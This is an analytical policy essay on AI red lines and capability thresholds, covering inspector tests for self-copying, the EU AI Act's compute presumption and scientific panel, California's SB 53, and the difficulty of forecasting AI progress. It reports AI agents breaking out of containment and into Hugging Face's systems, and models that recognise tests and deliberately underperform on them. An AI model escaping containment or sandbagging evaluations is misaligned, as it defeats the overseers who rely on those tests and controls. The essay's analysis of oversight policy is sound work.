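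Mitchell and colleagues then examine how 14 values, such as privacy, safety and efficiency, fare as autonomy increases. Up to the fourth level of autonomy, developers control which code an agent can use, so they can block it from contacting outsiders. An agent that writes its own code may create security breaches that nobody foresaw. The researchers find that giving up all control has many foreseeable harms and no clear benefit. They recall that in 1980 American computers falsely reported more than 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles, and people discovered the error by checking other warning systems.

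The claim about benefits is the argument's weak point. Mitchell and colleagues accept that AI agents can become more helpful and efficient as their autonomy grows, so full autonomy would have some advantages. The argument holds only if those advantages are small compared with the added danger, but they measure neither and rely mainly on earlier research, product marketing and industry surveys. They respond to people who hope that highly capable AI will help to end hunger or climate change by arguing that even such a system should remain under some human control. This is reasonable, because most of those benefits do not obviously require giving up that control.

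All four worked at Hugging Face, whose systems OpenAI's agents broke into in 2026. The break-in strengthens their case, but it also exposes a problem with their definition of a fully autonomous agent as one that can write and run code "beyond predefined constraints". An agent in a sealed test environment would not meet this definition until it got out, and by then a ban on developing it would be too late. Their table of levels leaves out the constraints, but under that version the ban would cover any coding assistant that runs the code it writes.

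### Could an inspector tell?

If a government adopted the Beijing red line on self-copying, an inspector could test an AI company's model by putting it on an isolated network with spare computers and a copy of its weights, telling it to copy itself, and seeing whether a second working copy appears. If one does, the model is probably over the line, although the company could object that the inspector helped by supplying the weights.

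If no copy appears, the inspector learns much less, because the model may have needed better tools or instructions, or may have recognised the test and held back. Current tests cannot rule out a harmful ability, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a statement by more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. An inspector could therefore catch some violations but could not certify that a company had complied. Regulators who strictly applied IDAIS's demand for convincing proof might have to stop every advanced model.

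The rule on self-improvement is even less precise. If a manager approves a three-month project in which AI agents design and train the next model, and the staff read only a weekly summary, the inspector will find a signed approval, but the statement leaves unclear whether reading summaries counts as human assistance. This half of the line has become more pressing. In September 2026 the organisers of the Global Call used AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026) to urge governments to limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.

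Berkeley's weapons threshold is easier to test. Raman and colleagues recommend uplift studies, in which one group of volunteers attempts a task with the model and another uses only ordinary sources. The difficulty is the word "substantially", which they define as "something greater than detectable". They suggest that a 10% gain in one respect, such as accuracy, would be detectable but not significant, and they give no number for the threshold.

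Suppose the government sets the threshold at 15 percentage points. In a harmless stand-in task, 20 of 100 volunteers succeed with the internet alone, and 30 of 100 succeed with the model. The estimated gain is 10 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −2 to 22. Raman and colleagues offer two ways to decide. The model passes if the inspector compares the estimate with the threshold. It does not pass if the inspector uses the upper end of the interval, and the company then has to run a larger study. At the same success rates, each group would need about 570 people to bring the upper end down to 15 points.

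An inspector can apply this threshold once somebody has chosen the task, the number and the decision rule. Those choices depend partly on how much harm the government will accept, and Raman and colleagues leave them open. Scientists who are not bound by a panel's mandate still mostly don't give numbers, so the official panels' rules are evidently not the only obstacle to naming a threshold.

Some researchers have given up on finding one decisive number. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) instead proposes monitoring a set of measurable indicators. It opens with the case of a criminal of limited skill who used an AI coding agent in early 2025 to extort 17 organisations in a month. It is unclear whether the extortion crossed the Beijing red line on cyberattacks, because a person was directing the agent.

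Rules about what companies do are usually easier to check than rules about what models can do. In October 2026 about 400 scientists asked developers to initially isolate advanced models from outside networks and submit to independent oversight, according to Reuters' *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026). An inspector can check for isolation by looking for a network connection. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) also examines how to verify a duty to test models regularly. But such rules are a weaker guarantee of safety, because a company could run every required test and still miss a dangerous ability.

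### What scientists agreed on in Singapore

The Singapore Consensus grew out of a meeting in May 2026. Its contributors came from universities, governments and rival companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba and Huawei. They describe it as a consensus on research priorities, "not a policy document".

It treats red lines and thresholds as unfinished research. Its priorities include "defining clear, operationalizable red lines" for loss of control and developing practical thresholds for unacceptable biological and chemical risks. Bengio, Yao and Xue Lan, a dean at Tsinghua University, sit on its steering committee, and all three had signed the Beijing lines two years earlier. The two positions are consistent, because one can be sure that self-copying AI is too dangerous without knowing how to test for it.

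The document treats "unacceptable" risk as something for researchers to define, although that is partly a value judgment. Companies may have found it easier to agree on a research programme because it postpones that judgment. The research would still help whoever eventually makes the judgment. The contributors also suggest that even competitors may benefit from cooperating on carefully defined thresholds.

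### What governments had done by December 2026

Governments had accepted a few red lines before the Global Call. In 2021 all 193 members of UNESCO adopted a recommendation against using AI for social scoring and mass surveillance. In 2024 the leaders of the United States and China agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. These commitments concern uses of AI, so governments did not need to agree on how to measure a model's abilities.

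Most of the newer proposals do require such measurements. The study of twenty middle powers finds that their rules fit poorly with the international debate, which centers on requiring developers to show before release that a model lacks a specified dangerous ability. A treaty on capabilities would therefore commit many governments to a requirement they do not yet impose at home.

In autumn 2026, the UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, called for international red lines on AI (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*). Later in September, world leaders at the General Assembly called for pacing and coordination. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, welcomed the leaders' call but wanted practical solutions (Aguirre, 2026, *Statement*). The 400 scientists then proposed an international body to set containment standards and keep a register of serious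 security incidents. A few days before their proposal, the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, had told Reuters that the bloc's AI Act was enough to deal with rogue AI systems.

The commitments that followed fell well short of red lines. The September White House accord is voluntary and has no formal enforcement mechanism, Reuters noted. The Paris Call of 9 November, an international declaration on AI safety, sets no common risk limits.

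On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to agree on a global framework within a year (Euronews, *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year*, 2026). By early December, they had not reached the kind of agreement proposed in the Global Call. Even if they meet Guterres's deadline, they will probably do so almost eleven months after the Global Call's target date.

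Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argued in March that rapid progress on global rules might become politically possible only in a crisis. Governments mostly responded to the later break-in at Hugging Face with voluntary promises, so it was apparently not a big enough crisis. Some of the pressure for rules now comes from within the industry. According to Fauchet's *The AI race needs global rules, not voluntary promises* (2026), Pachocki has proposed that developers agree on common capability limits and not cross them until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Fauchet supports the idea but asks what exactly the limits would be, how to test them and who would monitor compliance.

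### Four roles, and one scientist in at least two of them

The political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. described four roles for scientists in *The Honest Broker* (2007). A minister might have to decide whether a company may release a model with strong hacking skills.

- A pure scientist publishes research on such models without taking an interest in the decision.
- A science arbiter answers the minister's factual questions, such as whether the model can break into a power company's network.
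- An issue advocate urges the minister to block the release, or otherwise tries to narrow the choice.
- An honest broker sets out the alternatives, from full release to a ban, with the likely consequences of each, and leaves the minister to choose.

Pielke considers all four roles legitimate but objects to stealth advocacy, in which scientists argue for one option as if they were only reporting the facts. He also thinks honest brokering usually works best in a committee, since people with different views are less likely to overlook an alternative.

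Bengio leads both official assessments of AI. In that work he is mainly a science arbiter, and an honest broker where the reports set out options. Xinhua quoted him in July 2026, as co-chair of the UN Panel, saying that science cannot currently guarantee that AI will not cause catastrophic harm. Ministers can disagree about how to respond to that finding. He is also an issue advocate, having signed the Beijing lines two months before his team published its interim report, and later the Global Call.

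The overlap was closest in autumn 2026. The UN Panel's brief of 21 September listed incident reporting and independent scrutiny as options without recommending them. Three weeks later, Bengio joined the 400 scientists in calling for an incident register and independent oversight. A minister who read both texts could reasonably wonder whether the brief's options were meant as recommendations.

This is the main objection to his double role. Panels need the trust even of governments that dislike their findings, and a government that opposes limits on AI can now point out that the chair has campaigned for such limits. Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, written by a former negotiator for developing countries, warns that such institutions lose authority if they fail to balance scientific credibility with political legitimacy. The Panel's independence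 is already under scrutiny because Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, reports close links between the Panel and donors who financed AI companies it has assessed. That complaint is about money, not advocacy, but it makes further doubts harder for the Panel to withstand.

Bengio's defenders can reply that he keeps the roles apart by using separate documents. The calls carry the names of their signatories, and the assessments contain neither the Beijing lines nor a demand for a treaty. Because he advocates openly, readers can look for bias in the reports, which would be harder if he held the same views in private. On Pielke's account, open advocacy is much better than stealth advocacy. The public also wouldn't gain much if the scientists who know the evidence best had to keep their conclusions to themselves.

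The reply is stronger for the UN Panel, where Bengio is one of 40 members, than for the International AI Safety Report, where he has the final say. But the Panel's other co-chair, Maria Ressa, also signed the Global Call, before her appointment. Publishing red lines in a separate document also cannot fully keep a scientist's views on them from influencing which risks an assessment covers and what it emphasises. And the roles are less separate than they could be, because the Global Call lists Bengio as chair of the International AI Safety Report, among his other posts, and Sören Mindermann as the Report's scientific lead.

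Jean Jouzel's signature on the same call is less of a problem, because he is a former vice-chair of the IPCC and does not lead an assessment of AI. Asking every panel leader to leave office before signing would be excessive when AI is changing so quickly. But leaders could leave their panel titles off such calls, list the calls they have signed in the panel's reports, and let colleagues who have not signed oversee any passage assessing the same proposals. Researchers have used surveys to study whether such advocacy reduces public trust.

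## Expert advice on thresholds written into law: the European Union and California

In the European Union, 60 experts, including Yoshua Bengio, now have a legal power to warn the regulator about a particular AI model, whereas the scientists who signed calls for red lines were speaking for themselves. California also took expert advice before it wrote thresholds into its law on frontier AI. Lawmakers in both places chose the same measure, the amount of computation used to train a model.

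### The European presumption

The AI Act puts extra duties on general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", which mainly means models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced ones. Nobody can test a model's capabilities before it exists, so the Act presumes that a model belongs in this category if training it took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are basic steps of arithmetic. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) explains that a company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass this figure. The company must also evaluate the model, reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack.

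The figure is an easily measured proxy for a capability threshold, and crossing it brings scrutiny, not a ban. Because the proxy will sometimes be wrong, the law allows corrections in both directions. A company above the line can contest the presumption by showing that its model's capabilities do not create a systemic risk, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). The Commission can also designate a model below the line if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, according to the Act's text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page.

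### Qualified alerts

Article 68 of the Act provides for the panel, and Article 90 lets it send a "qualified alert" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules on general-purpose models. According to the text on ai-act-law.eu, the panel can send an alert if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk. It must state its reasons and the relevant facts. Because an alert can have serious consequences for a company, the implementing regulation published on EUR-Lex requires at least a simple majority to send one.

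The Commission "may" then use its powers to look into the matter, after informing a board of national representatives, but it does not have to. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine companies up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

The European Commission appointed the panel's members in June 2026 for two years. Most are academics, and no more than three are from any one country. The Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* page lists Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor, as chair and Nicolas Moës as vice-chair. Another member is Markus Anderljung, who wrote with Koessler and Schuett on how to derive capability thresholds from risk thresholds.

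In October the panel held a special meeting on AI models that had escaped their developers' control. It then contributed questions to the AI Office's information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The Commission wanted to know about every case in which a model had breached containment, including whether the EU was affected and what the companies had changed since. In late November the panel began planning its work on cyber risk, manipulation, weapons and loss of control. The Commission's account of the panel's activities up to then mentions no qualified alert.

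Even without issuing an alert, the European panel can suggest questions to a regulator that can fine a company for not answering. This gives it an advantage over the UN Panel, which had to rely mostly on what companies chose to disclose about the Hugging Face break-in. The European experts have this access because they work with the regulator, and they did not have to recommend a policy to get it.

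### Why the number has not moved

Almost everybody involved seems to think that the 10^25 threshold is out of date. The Commission can change it through a delegated act, without a new law. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported in July 2025 that France and Germany wanted a higher figure to ease the burden on local firms, and that Bengio was among the experts who supported a revision. *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) listed a review of the figure among the Commission's priorities for 2026. By April 2026 the Commission still had not committed to a change, although tens of models were about to exceed the threshold (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*). Lawmakers amended other parts of the Act that year, but the official text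 of late July still has 10^25, and there is no sign of a revision since.

Erben and colleagues, writing as outside experts for the European Commission's research centre, recommended a threshold of 10^26 floating-point operations. They think regulators should use training computation to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and that the current threshold also covers older models that probably pose no systemic risk.

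The reasoning of Erben and colleagues shows that little of the choice of threshold is scientific. Algorithms are becoming more efficient, so a given amount of computation produces a more capable model each year, which is a reason to lower the threshold. But society also adapts to each level of capability, and a regulator can thoroughly evaluate only a limited number of models, which are reasons to raise it. Research cannot settle how to weigh these reasons against each other, and Erben and colleagues admit that such questions are hard to answer "from a purely scientific perspective".

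The regulator's capacity is an especially awkward reason for choosing a threshold, because it makes the experts' figure depend partly on a budget that politicians set. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put the staff of the EU's evaluation unit at 36. With several times as many people, the unit could handle a lower threshold. Erben and colleagues acknowledge this, but a minister who quotes their figure may not mention it.

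Raising the threshold once would also not help for long. Training computation for notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024. At that rate, the largest training runs grow tenfold in 17 to 20 months, so 10^26 would soon be as outdated as 10^25 is now. Erben and colleagues suggest reviewing the threshold twice a year or tying it to the frontier, for instance at a tenth of the computation used in the largest known training run. An automatic rule would avoid a political fight every six months, but it would measure how a model compares with the largest ones rather than how dangerous it is. If the leading companies scaled up quickly, a model could drop out of the regulated group without becoming any safer.

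### What California's experts preferred

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an AI safety bill called SB 1047 in September 2024 and asked three academic leaders for advice on what to do instead. Their group, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, published its report in June 2025. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, take no position on any bill, but they spend a chapter on how to design thresholds. They distinguish four kinds:

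| What the threshold measures | Example for AI | A precedent elsewhere | The group's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Number of employees | US firms with ten or fewer workers can skip some injury records | Generally undesirable |
| The cost of the model | Computation used in training | US plants need a permit above a set tonnage of air pollution | Not alone, but possibly as a first filter |
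| The model itself | Score on a test of finding software flaws | US law caps lead in children's products at 100 parts per million | Promising, with practical problems |
| Its impact | Number of commercial users | Platforms with 45 million monthly users in the EU face extra rules | Promising, with practical problems |

The group generally advises choosing a measure that fits the purpose of the law. A state that wants to protect start-ups can exempt small firms, while one that wants to prevent misuse should look at what models can do. Headcount is a poor measure for preventing misuse, because small companies such as DeepSeek can build very influential models, and a large company in another industry may only be experimenting with AI.

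Bommasani and colleagues then add three practical tests: how early anyone can measure the quantity, whether people agree on how to measure it, and whether outsiders can check the result. A company can estimate training computation before it starts, but the estimate predicts risk poorly because it doesn't account for how people will distribute and use the model. Test results track risk more closely, but they arrive only after training, and it is unclear which tests to trust. Impact tracks risk more closely still, but nobody can observe it until the model is in use. Better measures of harm generally become available later. This is a good argument for the group's compromise, in which regulators screen models by computation and then look at them more closely.

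The compromise was the group's judgment and did not reflect a scientific consensus. Commenters on the group's draft agreed that thresholds must change over time, but some thought computation thresholds were necessary, while others wanted the group to reject them more firmly. Bommasani wrote elsewhere that year that the literature showed "a clear lack of consensus" on them. The Institute for Law & AI commented that any threshold will become obsolete, so lawmakers should make definitions quick and easy to update. In its final report, the group also called for a way to replace the measure itself, as well as the number.

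### What the legislature kept

SB 53 became law in September 2025. It defines a frontier model as one that took more than 10^26 operations to train, including later fine-tuning. Any company that trains one has some duties, but most fall on "large frontier developers", those whose revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million the year before (PolicyRisk, *California SB 53*). Large developers must publish a safety framework that includes their own thresholds for capabilities that could pose a "catastrophic risk". MultiState (2025) summarises this as a risk of serious injury to more than 50 people or $1 billion in damage, though deaths also count towards the 50.

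The definition of catastrophic risk sets the size of the harm but no acceptable probability, so it is an incomplete risk threshold. Developers have to complete it when they decide which capabilities would make such harm possible. The working group had warned of a similar problem with an earlier New York law, which let companies decide for themselves whether its rules covered them. Many concluded that the rules did not. SB 53 avoids this problem for its scope by using computation and revenue, which are fairly objective, but it still leaves developers to judge the capabilities that matter most.

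Using computation as a filter follows the group's advice. The revenue test is harder to reconcile with it, because revenue is a property of the developer. Combining the two tests at least excludes large firms that do not train frontier models, but a small company with a dangerous model escapes most of the duties. In the law's findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, the legislature accepts that smaller companies or models behind the frontier may need further legislation.

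Opposition to the bill explains some of the differences. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), legislators responded by raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and dropping a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. They also removed the attorney general's power to adjust who the law covers. Instead, the state's Department of Technology will recommend updated definitions to the legislature every year, starting in 2027. It must consider international standards and the views of academics, industry and others, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). SB 1047, passed by the legislature the year before, would have let a state agency update its definition by regulation.

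The group had insisted that thresholds should be easy to change, but the legislature followed this part of its advice the least, and every revision now needs a new statute. The Commission can revise its threshold by itself but has not done so, which suggests that an easy procedure does not help much if officials are reluctant to use it.

### One model under both laws

Suppose a company with a yearly revenue of $300 million offers an AI model in both Europe and California. The model has 100 billion parameters and was trained on 13 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter per token, so the total is 6 × 10^11 × 1.3 × 10^13 = 7.8 × 10^24 operations, which is below both thresholds. Independent testers then find that the model can complete all ten stages of the invented attack on a power company.

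In Europe, the panel can vote to alert the Commission to the model. The Commission can then investigate and, if it finds that the model's capabilities match those of the most advanced models, designate it as posing systemic risk. In California, SB 53 does not apply to the model, even if it is very good at hacking. The Department of Technology could recommend a wider definition in its next yearly report, and the legislature could pass it in time to cover later models.

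If the company trains bigger versions, the results are as follows:

| Operations used in training | European Union | California |
|---|---|---|
| 7.8 × 10^24 | No presumption, but the Commission may designate the model | SB 53 does not apply |
| 5 × 10^25 | Presumption of systemic risk, which the company may contest | SB 53 does not apply |
| 2 × 10^26 | Presumption of systemic risk, which the company may contest | The company must publish a transparency report |

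If its revenue had been above $500 million, the company would also have to publish a framework for the largest version. According to Mayer Brown (2025), it would have to send the state's emergency office summaries, normally every three months, of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using the model internally.

If the Commission adopted a threshold of 10^26, the presumption would no longer cover the middle version, and only a designation could bring it under the stricter rules. A higher threshold would therefore leave more models to the judgment of the panel and the Commission. Governments that want a higher threshold to reduce the burden on business might get less predictable rules.

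### Who answers for the line?

None of these experts can set a binding threshold, the most prescriptive step on the scale. Erben and colleagues are one step below that, since they recommend a number. The California group falls between mapping options and recommending a specific threshold, because it favours some kinds of threshold but gives no figures. California's Department of Technology will recommend definitions, but it is a government agency, not a scientific panel.

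The European panel is harder to classify because an alert is a warning, which is only the second step, but it concerns one company's product and can start an investigation. When the panel reports that a model seems to meet the conditions for systemic risk, it is in effect recommending that the Commission regulate that model. But lawmakers have already chosen the conditions and the consequences, so the experts are applying a standard set by others. They are in a similar position to the acid rain scientists, who calculated damage limits because governments had asked for them.

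Advice is more useful when it is this closely connected to the law. The panel was helping to question companies within five months of its appointment, while the UN Panel's findings have no legal effect. But this connection has not made the thresholds quicker to change. The delay is political, since the Commission has yet to act on the specific number that experts gave it in 2025.

Experts risk being blamed for choices that belong to politicians. If the Commission raises the threshold to 10^26 and a model just below it causes a disaster, officials can point to the study that recommended the figure, even though it was based partly on the size of the Commission's own staff. Experts who issue alerts face a similar risk. Whether a danger is "concrete" enough to justify an alert is a question of inductive risk, and a company that loses access to the European market will look for bias in whoever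 issued it. The company could point to Bengio, who has campaigned for limits on AI and supported revising the threshold before he joined the panel.

These risks seem worth taking as long as crossing a threshold leads only to scrutiny. A false alarm then means some tests and paperwork for a company, while a missed warning could do much more harm, so the experts can reasonably act on suspicion, as Article 90 allows. If an alert could stop a release by itself, a majority of 60 appointed scientists would decide how much risk Europe accepts, and voters could not remove them.

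The Commission's freedom to ignore an alert protects the panel from that role, but it also lets officials quietly drop a warning that would cause trouble with Washington or a European company. The Act would work better if the Commission had to publish its reasons whenever it took no action on an alert. The panel could also publish its standard of proof before it has a particular company in mind, which would make it harder to accuse members of bending the standard to suit the case.

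## What panels can say when evidence about future AI is thin

California and the European Union use training computation as a stand-in for what models can do. People can be unsure when models will gain an ability, whether tests can detect it and how much harm it would do. A common objection to setting capability thresholds directly combines these doubts into the claim that nobody knows enough about future AI to say where the thresholds should be. A capability threshold does not need a date, so bad forecasts alone are no reason to avoid one, though they do affect how long a government has to prepare.

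### Forecasts that were mostly too slow

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts. Superforecasters, who have the best record of predicting geopolitical events, underestimated AI the most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but were still too slow, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Some of the misses were large:

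| Subject | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that models complete 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
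| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | September 2026 |

Todd was more optimistic about both test scores than most other forecasters. He also expected models to reach 97% on FrontierMath in 2030. A government that planned a testing agency around his forecast in August 2025 would have expected to have more than four years, but models almost reached 97% in 13 months.

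Forecasters have predicted some AI developments well and others badly. In a survey described in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. The same forecasters underestimated progress on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, by 20 percentage points, which is worrying for anyone setting a threshold for cyberattacks. But people who underestimate what AI can do don't necessarily underestimate the harm it causes. Most forecasters rightly expected AI to have little effect on GDP and employment by now, according to Todd.

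### One model, several scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games that come without instructions, so an AI agent has to work out the rules and the goal. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every game and leading models scored under 1%. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% with the standard setup and, as Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026*, 100% with a special one.

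Suppose a government had decided in March to inspect any model that scored 50%. (The test measures reasoning, not danger, so this is only an illustration.) The line would have looked remote. By September, whether a model had crossed it depended on the settings, as the scores in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* show:

| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Setup adapted to the provider |
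|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

In the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it saves. The adapted setup also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between steps and condenses long conversations. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already described how such changes affected an earlier model.

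A regulator could specify one test setup in the rule, which would make scores comparable, but an attacker would not keep to it. For dangerous abilities, it makes more sense to test with the best known setup. An unchanged model could then cross the threshold months after release because somebody had found a better setup. The rule would therefore have to require new tests after release.

The speed of the rise also affects where to put a warning sign. Going from 1% to about 64% takes six doublings, and models did nearly that in about six months. If scores had climbed steadily instead of jumping with each new model, a warning at 30% would have come about a month before they reached 60%. Todd admits he was slow to see that a rise from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as one from 10% to 20%. On a test like this, a useful warning sign has to be near the bottom of the scale, even though scores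 there still look harmless.

### What scores leave out

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI lists several reasons to distrust test results. A model may have memorised the answers to a public test, which makes it look more capable than it is. Other tests have become so easy that they can't distinguish a very good model from a better one. The best models now correctly answer about 95% of the questions on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science, up from 36% in 2023. Agents that use tools on long tasks are also harder to test, especially when several of them interact.

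The Panel also warns that models that recognise a test may deliberately do badly on it, either on their own or because somebody told them to. This is a worse problem than memorisation for a threshold meant to catch dangerous models, because a low score is then little evidence that a model is safe. Outsiders can't easily check, because developers control most of the data.

Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, describes a test that has become too easy. METR, her employer, estimates the length of the software tasks that a model can complete about half the time, measured by how many hours they take a human expert. In January she predicted that the best model would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026. By early March the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was already about 12 hours, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, partly because METR had few tasks that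 were long enough. If a law had set the limit at 24 hours, the model could have been anywhere from less than a quarter of the limit to nearly three times the limit.

The UN Panel calls the evidence dilemma "serious but not insurmountable" and suggests responses including harder tests in realistic environments, methods for examining what happens inside a model, and monitoring after release. The Panel may be right, but the new tests are expensive, and examining the inside of a closed model requires access from its developer.

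Independent reviewers have recently had some of this access. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026), METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes assessed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment. They thought the claim was probably true, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, rather than because of safeguards or training. They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. If those methods would miss it, Anthropic could have reached the same conclusion about a more dangerous model. The review was fairly lightweight and relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

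METR had much more access for its next review, on AI that automates AI research. In May METR (2026) had found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that this risk was very low. In November METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers. Even people who saw the evidence could plausibly interpret much of it in several ways. More disclosure would help, but governments also need to decide in advance what happens when experts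 cannot tell whether a model has crossed a threshold.

### Words for doubt

The IPCC has long reported uncertain findings to governments, and guidance it adopted in 2010 gives its authors two scales for doing so. Confidence runs from very low to very high and depends on the quality and amount of evidence and on how far experts agree. Likelihood terms stand for probabilities: "very likely" means at least 90%, "likely" at least 66%, "unlikely" at most 33% and "exceptionally unlikely" at most 1%. Authors normally give a likelihood only when they have high confidence in the finding.

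An AI panel could use the same scales to separate what it knows from what it suspects. It might write that a model will very likely complete all ten stages of the simulated attack on a power company within a year (high confidence), and that such a model would enable a novice to carry out a real attack (low confidence). A minister would then know that the panel is unsure how well the simulation predicts real attacks, and could fund research on that.

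Probability words are less useful without numbers. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that its models are "unlikely to have strong covert capabilities". On the IPCC's scale, "unlikely" can mean a chance of up to one in three. A chance that high would not be very reassuring, but Anthropic may mean something much smaller. Even the IPCC's defined terms cause misunderstandings. In 2009 the psychologist David Budescu and colleagues found that readers took them to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Printing the number beside the word helps reduce such misunderstandings.

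The 2010 guidance also advises authors to reserve low-confidence findings for matters of major concern. A panel that follows this advice lets the seriousness of a danger influence whether it reports weak evidence, which is an open way of handling inductive risk. Many of the most serious claims about AI rest on weak evidence, so the advice applies to them.

### Surveys and scenarios

When data are missing, a panel can survey experts systematically. LEAP, a panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute, puts the same questions to AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Participants give ranges as well as central estimates, so researchers can check both how accurate they were and whether they were overconfident.

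The December 2024 survey that produced the 2054 estimate chose respondents who had published at leading AI conferences, which makes them experts on AI but not necessarily on forecasting. One remedy is structured expert judgment, in which organisers first ask questions whose answers they know, then give more weight to the people who did well. In 2019 Jonathan Bamber and colleagues used this method with 22 specialists to estimate how much melting ice sheets would raise sea levels. It should suit AI because many forecasts can be checked within months, but skill at predicting test scores may not carry over to predicting catastrophes.

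AI systems may soon do some of this forecasting. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that they now match or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions. It is less clear how well they handle the conditional questions that matter most for thresholds, such as how much a six-month delay to a model's release would reduce the chance of a major cyberattack.

A scenario describes one possible future in detail, and can be useful even if nobody knows how probable it is. *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, described AI progress through 2027 in enough detail to be checked later. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in February that measurable progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and they raised this to about 75% in July. By November, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) thought AI was already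 speeding up AI research by an amount the scenario had not predicted until five months later. They all now expected fully automated AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slowed progress.

That revision relies heavily on METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. A panel should not base a threshold on a number this uncertain, but it could still use scenarios to identify signs that events were moving faster than governments had planned for. It would need several scenarios, because readers tend to treat a single vivid one as a prediction.

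### Declining to give a probability

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in 2024 that estimates of existential risk from AI, meaning the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster, are too unreliable to guide policy. An insurer can estimate the chance of a house fire from past fires, and an astronomer can calculate the chance of an asteroid impact from physics. In their view, neither method works for existential risk from AI, so the estimates are only opinions expressed as numbers. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes Narayanan and Kapoor as saying, "We have no past data to calibrate our predictions."

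Forecasts of the risk from AI vary widely. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Months of discussion did little to narrow the gap. A government that banned a product because of the 3% estimate would have trouble explaining why it had ignored the lower one.

Refusing to estimate a risk also favours a policy. If the law lets a company release a model unless somebody shows that it is dangerous, the release goes ahead when scientists say they have no reliable estimate. The model stays off the market if the company must first show that it is safe, as with a new medicine. Scientists who decline to give a number therefore leave the outcome to whoever assigned the burden of proof, and in most countries the current rule helps the developer.

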